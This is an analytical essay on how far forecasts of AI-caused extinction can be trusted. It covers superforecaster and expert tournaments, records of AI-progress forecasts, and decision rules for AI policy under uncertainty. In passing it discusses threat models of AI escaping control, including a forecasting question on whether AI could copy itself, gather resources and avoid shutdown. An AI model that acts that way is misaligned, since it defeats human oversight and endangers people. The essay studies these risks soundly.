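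Alexander, who is enthusiastic about these systems, makes a similar distinction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes paying $8 for a five-minute AI forecast of whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The AI's forecast was 7%, a rival system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. He then asked both systems about something he wants to happen, a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He kept his own opinion because he thought the question was too unlike the ones anyone had tested them on. It would take roughly 750 independent questions about equally unusual treaties to find out which system was closer.

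## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI and to the long run

People who trust superforecasters on AI extinction assume that skill on short-run, familiar questions carries over to a long-run, unfamiliar one. The XPT is the best test of this so far, because its organisers asked the same people about events due within a few years and about human extinction by 2100. In a first comparison, based on the short-run questions that have resolved, the people with better scores were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so we can't use the scores to decide whose estimate to believe.

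### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably reversed, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

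Participants worked through four stages, arguing in teams, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations and used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The table gives the median probability that AI would cause each.

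| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups did give similar, sensible answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe. We would expect this if much of forecasting skill consists of finding a good base rate and adjusting it, because careful people have no common starting point when there is no base rate.

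Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants were impartially weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-range and short-range forecasts could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

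The tournament's design may also have affected the results. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* add that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% therefore comes from 29 people who volunteered for a long tournament on existential risk and mostly stayed with it, and a different group of AI researchers might well have given another number.

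*Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (Dickens, 2025) describes another survey of AI experts, from 2023, that produced inconsistent answers. The median expert gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this failure would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Dickens would like to adopt an aggregate forecast of extinction as readily as he adopts Metaculus's election forecasts, but he hasn't found one he trusts.

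### The first 38 outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Four of them were about tests of AI ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

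| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts seem to have expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but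 less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Both rules would put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0%, so their good scores, like Hugo's in the quiet years, don't help us estimate that risk.

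The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. Taking the median helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but much less when most are wrong in the same direction, as they were on AI.

The tournament's most important result is that participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Knowing who has been right so far therefore gives almost no help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

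Still, 38 questions are too few to rule out a moderate link, because each person's score depends partly on luck. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would show up as only about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation that size. A true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.3, which the institute would probably have noticed. So on these assumptions, the result is evidence that the best forecasters don't clearly favour one side, though they might lean towards one.

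The four AI results also provide less evidence than they seem to. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the record would favour the experts on AI progress by about 65 to 1. But much the same advances in AI lay behind all four, so they may be closer to one result than to four, and one result would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

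More short-run questions might not show whose forecasts of extinction to trust. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that when his team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' median forecasts on short-run questions hardly differed. If two groups give the same forecasts, the outcomes can't show which group is more accurate, however many questions they answer. Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of outcomes to show who was right.

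The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes at least one on which the groups disagree. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that can do any mental work people can. If Bostrom affirms it, that will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will be favoured by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

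A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both have excellent records, give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster does. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample, picked partly because it was striking. Still, the example makes it harder to claim that good forecasters as a whole think the risk is low.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

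In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller study of AI risk alone. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in effective altruism suggested the worried experts. The institute wanted people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how widely informed opinion varies.

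The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.10% and the median worried expert put it at 25%. After eight weeks, in which the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried expert 31, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Persuasion didn't account for all of this change. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

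By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The institute also asked participants to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

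That is a small change for such an alarming discovery, and the sceptics' estimates help explain it. According to Karger, they gave the finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%, still far below 20%. It is hard to imagine a single question settling most of the dispute because, as the institute points out, people who expected some answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

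The two groups agreed closely on how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried expert 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, we can divide each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of such AI to get the chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. The result is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the worried experts, so almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

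The institute traced the disagreement to four questions: how long AI will take to go from matching people to far surpassing them at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain hard even for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. On the first question, the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

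However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. The worried experts gave 40%. Because this question covered both a longer period and milder disasters, we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

The disagreement rested on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No outcome has shown which reference class suits AI. The worried experts were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Researchers could test, on ordinary questions, whether people who trust such arguments forecast better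 or worse than people who don't.

### How AI forecasts have done since

Most forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

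| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
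| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points, but on a curve like this one, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

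Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were accurate on some measures and too low on others. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

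The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the best current view of what forecasters expect. It covers a survey of the institute's standing panel between 20 April and 11 May. Panelists forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey began. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model.

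Superforecasters have revised their views on AI. Panel members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster moved from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as far as the average expert. The panel also forecast AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046. The definitions differ, but superforecasters no longer appear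 to expect such AI later than experts do.

Forecasters still deserve some trust on AI despite these misses. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than educated members of the public, and a reader who ignores them will probably fall back on a guess more like the public's. Their errors on AI ability have also mostly been in the same direction, so a reader can correct for them, as a trader can correct for political prices that are too close to 50%. Where there is a clear trend, as there is for many AI tests, a reader can also extend it and compare the result with the forecast.

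These remedies all depend on outcomes, however, so they don't help with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Even a forecaster with no bias about AI would face the problem of predicting far into the future. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 search for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead. He found many old forecasts but could learn little from them.

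Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary vaccines that most people could get. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, even though forecasters can easily build a good record by predicting things like continued population growth.

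Long-range forecasts were also hard to score afterwards. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of over 400 of them, and its researchers treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that three space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

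Tetlock's work before the Good Judgment Project avoids most of these problems. From the late 1980s he asked experts and non-experts for probabilities on precise questions about politics and economics. By 2005 he could compare forecasts one or two years ahead with longer-range ones, mostly three to five years ahead. The table shows his scores as percentages, based on his own explanation of what they mean.

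| Forecasters | Horizon | Average gap between stated probability and frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but the table shows only a small decline, which somewhat surprised Muehlhauser. People often quote Tetlock's line as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The figures for one or two years are more discouraging. The experts were already poorly calibrated, and knowing the subject gave them almost no advantage over people who didn't, so they had little skill to lose at longer range.

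Superforecasters start out much more accurate than ordinary forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were close to chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters were still well above chance and about as good as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. He may be right, but a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers 78 years, and nobody can tell from one year of data how accuracy changes over the other 77.

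Tetlock's early work also produced forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons, some looking 25 years ahead, which researchers finished scoring in 2022. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. This is probably the most hopeful evidence for long-range forecasting, since it suggests that knowledge can remain useful for decades on some subjects. If the pattern held for AI, it would be a reason to give experts more weight, because they did better than superforecasters on the XPT's four AI tests. But borders rarely move, whereas AI changes so fast that panel members' forecasts for December were nearly out of date in May.

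Data from forecasting websites don't settle whether forecasting skill carries over to the long run. Dickens cites an analysis of Metaculus that found forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. As on Kalshi, though, the mix of questions differs between horizons. Many long-range questions are about whether something dramatic will happen, and the answer is usually no, so a site could have good scores at ten years because its ten-year questions were easy.

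### From faster progress to higher risk

People also often conclude that forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities must have underestimated its dangers too, so their estimates of catastrophe should be higher. This argument has some merit. If only very capable AI could kill everyone, the chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly the chance that such AI is built in time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Faster progress raises the chance that it is built in time.

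In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. (The figure is lower than 0.38% because not all the superforecasters took part.) When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1%, and the experts in the same survey raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So if superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would more than quadruple, but it would still be half the experts' initial estimate and a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

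The gap survives for the same reason that two people could still disagree a hundredfold after a warning sign had appeared. Faster progress makes very capable AI more likely by 2100, but the two groups mainly disagree about whether such AI would be safe, which faster progress doesn't show. Both groups in the 22-person study already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so their disagreement was largely about safety from the start.

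Real forecasters might also change their minds about the danger of powerful AI once they see it arriving early. The most obvious reason, which Alexander mentions, is that people would have less time to learn how to control it. But he doubted that this would move superforecasters much, because most participants had expected AGI by 2100 anyway. When the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, they mostly kept their estimates. Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. We can't yet tell from outcomes which reaction was better.

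Progress can also lower estimates. Some of the worried experts said they would worry less if AI hadn't shown the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, because several years of rapid improvement would have passed without the danger they expected. People can also expect rapid progress without expecting it to go badly. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts.

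A better argument for raising superforecasters' estimates is that their low numbers for extinction and for AI tests may have the same cause, the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption failed on the tests, we should trust it less on extinction. This seems right, and it is some reason to think 0.38% is more likely too low than too high. But the same assumption did well on hydrogen, carbon capture and AI's effect on employment, where the people who expected rapid change were wrong. A catastrophe would need both a very capable AI and a drastic change in the physical world or society. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI improves but been about right on how fast the rest of the world changes, and nobody knows which record is the better guide to extinction.

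## How to act on a probability that cannot be checked

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can know whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither number justifies restricting AI, partly because they distrust the numbers and partly because of their view of what a government owes the people whose freedom it limits.

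### Explaining the number to the people it affects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast forecasts of extinction from AI with a tip for the Kentucky Derby. A tipster doesn't have to give reasons, because listeners can ignore the tip. But people can't ignore a law, so they argue that a policymaker who restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to explain where it came from. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

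Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It would mainly burden the people and companies who benefit from such models. If they asked why it was necessary, a median estimate of 3% from 29 experts would be a weak justification.

The argument is weaker against policies that restrict nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts requiring a licence to develop certain models with paying for defences against AI risks. They also write that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating the principle, which is one reason they distrust cost-benefit calculations about AI.

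A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of making laws. The point about responsibility applies well to misuse, where a terrorist does the harm and the AI company only made the tool. It applies less well to loss of control, because a company whose own AI escaped its control and killed people would bear much of the responsibility.

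The same essay describes how the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a fair warning about restricting a technology too early, but unlike extinction, that kind of mistake can be undone.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the use of these estimates in cost-benefit calculations. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone counts as 80 million deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance counts as 8,000. Some people would also count everyone who might have been born later, which makes the loss far larger or even infinite.

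They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the loss from wrongly not believing is infinite. If extinction were an infinite loss, a probability of 0.0001% would justify the same policies as 50%, and forecasters would have no reason to argue about the difference.

This is a good objection to calculations that use infinite stakes or extremely small probabilities. Such calculations don't even reliably favour restricting AI. Suppose someone claims that a licensing scheme has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Someone else could reply that it has a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, by leaving the most powerful AI in the hands of one careless company, and nobody could show which number was closer to the truth.

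Narayanan and Kapoor extend the worry to a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the comparison with Pascal's wager fits badly there. A homeowner who learned that her house had a 1% chance of burning down this year would reasonably want insurance. Many people who want strong action also think the risk is far above 1%. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study ended with a median of 20% for their definition of existential catastrophe. That estimate may be badly wrong, but an argument that starts from 20% doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny number by a huge one.

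### Whether doing nothing needs a number too

Critics reply that a government that does nothing still relies on an estimate. It has to divide its money and attention between AI, pandemics and many other dangers, and a sensible division depends on how likely each one is. This seems mostly right. We can't work out a government's estimate just from its inaction, because officials may think the available restrictions wouldn't work. But if they underestimate the danger from AI, people will suffer from the mistake whether or not anyone wrote down a probability.

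They also reply that unreliability undermines low estimates as much as high ones. We have no past cases, tested theory or scored forecasts to support either 3% or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", because campaigners for restrictions rely on high estimates, not low ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the critics by appealing to the burden of proof if they claim only that nobody has yet justified a particular restriction. A government can leave AI companies alone without having shown that the risk is low, just as a jury can acquit a defendant without proof of innocence.

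The principle that the state shouldn't restrict people because of a controversial belief they can reasonably reject doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could also apply the principle to AI companies. She could argue that they are endangering her because of their own controversial belief that their products are safe enough, which she can reasonably reject. The companies aren't the state, but governments often stop people from endangering others. The burden of proof also doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which needs its own evidence.

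### A restriction that pays only above 1%

An example with invented numbers shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose a restriction on AI development does 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units, and the restriction cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, from p to 0.9p. The expected reduction in harm is 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p units, so the restriction is worthwhile if p is above 1%.

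The two medians for extinction fall on either side of that threshold. The restriction costs 1 unit, and its expected saving is 0.38 units if the risk is 0.38% and 3 units if the risk is 3%. A government can't decide without judging whose estimate is better. Calling the risk "small" doesn't help, because both estimates are small.

The threshold is the loss from the restriction divided by the product of the loss from the catastrophe and the fraction of the risk removed. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 units, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both medians would be high enough to justify the restriction. If instead the restriction removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 10%, and both would be too low. If the restriction increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it wouldn't be justified at any probability. People disagree about these inputs too, so a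 better estimate of p wouldn't always settle whether the restriction is justified.

The decision also depends on how catastrophe is defined. The tournament's median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. If that outcome also carried a loss of 1,000 units, both groups would have reason to support the restriction, despite their disagreement.

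A government could build the burden of proof into the calculation. For example, it might restrict people only when the expected benefit is at least five times the harm done by the restriction, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 5%. This seems a reasonable way to give freedom extra weight, but officials would still need an estimate to know whether the risk was above 5%.

People can easily misjudge what a probability implies if they don't do the calculation. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. At that probability, the restriction in this example would be worth 15 times its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell this story, would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

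### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Some measures are worth taking whatever the probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government could instead spend 1 unit on better computer security for hospitals and power grids. This would prevent 1.2 units of damage from ordinary hackers and cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fiftieth. Its net benefit would be 0.2 + 20p, which is positive even if p is zero. In the table, the total expected loss includes the cost of the measure, minus any savings from stopping hackers.

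| Option | Total expected loss at 0.38% | Total expected loss at 3% | Gain over doing nothing at 0.38% | Gain over doing nothing at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.80 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict AI | 4.42 | 28.0 | −0.62 | 2.0 |
| Improve security | 3.52 | 29.2 | 0.28 | 0.8 |

Now suppose the government can afford only one of these measures and will say only that the risk is between 0.38% and 3%. It needs a rule for choosing a measure based on a range of probabilities.

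One rule, called maximin, compares the options by their worst expected result in the range and picks the one whose worst result is best. Manski's *Policy in an Uncertain World* includes it among the criteria for deciding with partial knowledge. All three options do worst at 3%, where restricting AI has the smallest expected loss, so the government restricts AI. The rule appeals to a cautious government because it keeps the expected loss to 28 units or less as long as the true risk is within the range.

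The problem is that the decision depends only on the highest probability in the range. The government acts as if it were sure the probability is 3%, even if it thinks 0.38% has much better support. If it widened the range to include someone's estimate of 50%, it would give up as much as 50 units for the same restriction. This revives part of the worry about Pascal's wager, since anyone who can get an extreme estimate into the range can control the policy.

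Another rule is to choose an option that does acceptably well throughout the range. If "acceptably" means better than doing nothing at every probability, improving security meets the test, but restricting AI does not because it fails at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five possible futures, partly to help officials design policies that can withstand different risks.

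The answer under this rule depends on what counts as acceptable. If the total expected loss must never exceed 29 units, restricting AI is the only policy that passes. Whoever sets the standard may therefore be choosing the policy. The rule can also lead the government to choose an acceptable policy over a better one. If the risk really is 3%, improving security gains 0.8 units when the government could have gained 2.

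A policy should also do more good than harm at both ends of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a commenter on AI as Normal Technology asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Some of their proposals might not help in that case. They admit that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend doing it cautiously for now. Suppose open models bring 1 unit of benefit and increase the probability of catastrophe by a twentieth of its current value. Encouraging them is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 2%, so the case for this policy depends on the disputed estimate as much as the case for the restriction does.

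A government could avoid both rules by turning the range into a single number. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that this is always possible. If the government is sure that either 3% or 0.38% is right, its weighted average is above 1% when it gives the 3% a weight above about 24%. Officials may find it easier to ask whether the experts' 3% has a one-in-four chance of being right than to choose a probability of extinction directly. But no outcome can show whether they chose the right weight, and defenders of ranges would object that officials may have no grounds for choosing one.

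### How firm the number is

A single number also leaves out things a decision-maker needs to know. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) recommend that analysts also report how reliable their evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate.

Two decisions by American presidents show why. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. But they had found no other part of the programme, so the director of the CIA told President Bush that their confidence was low, and Bush decided not to attack. In 2011 President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.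 Obama ordered the raid.

So Obama acted on a less certain judgement than the one Bush had declined to act on. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute this partly to what each president could gain by waiting. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and analysts could keep studying it. In Abbottabad, analysts had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how 223 national security officials respond to such information. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right and what analysts said about their evidence, their disagreements and the chance of learning more. All of these affected the officials' opinions. On a seven-point scale, their average support for delay was 4.31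 when analysts agreed and didn't expect to change their minds, and between 5.01 and 5.32 otherwise. The experiment shows that officials notice these distinctions, but because the cases were imaginary, it doesn't show whether using them leads to better decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about it vary widely. Most decision theorists think that someone who has settled on a probability and wants the best expected result shouldn't act differently just because the evidence is weak. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but think reliable evidence matters ethically when a policy harms people, as it does when a jury sends someone to prison. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a government must be able to justify its probability estimate.

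It is harder to say whether new information could soon change the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on whether misaligned AI is a real danger, and to monitor AI failures. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up study suggest the two sides would change their estimates only slightly.

The earlier example shows what such research might be worth. Suppose the government thinks 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be right. Restricting AI now has an expected gain of 0.69 units. If the government could first learn which estimate was right, it would restrict AI only if the answer was 3%, for an expected gain of 1 unit. The research is worth up to 0.31 units, provided that waiting does no harm. If the restriction would lose more than about a fifth of its effect during the wait, the government should act at once. So whether to wait depends on how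 soon dangerous AI might arrive, which people also dispute.

### Preparing for harm from any source

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, and called for a broad set of defences against AI risks. They think resilience is the most neglected of these defences and should become central. They expect very capable AI to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on making each model behave well or on keeping AI away from dangerous people.

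More concretely, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that governments pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power companies, reward experts who report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe. For example, screening can stop terrorists from buying dangerous material whether they learned about it from a textbook or a chatbot.

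People who disagree about the danger can support some of the same policies. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The article supports transparency from AI developers, independent audits, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The research organisation RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy, because experts disagree so strongly about the future.

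Resilience may do little against the worst outcomes, though. AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within ten years and to become able to do things that people now assume it can't. Better security at hospitals probably wouldn't stop an AI like that from killing everyone. In the example, improving security would still be worth its cost, but only because it also stops ordinary hackers.

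It also barely changes the dispute about restriction. If the government in the example can afford both measures and improves security first, the restriction saves 98p units instead of 100p. The threshold rises from 1% to about 1.02%, and officials still have to decide whether the risk is above or below it.
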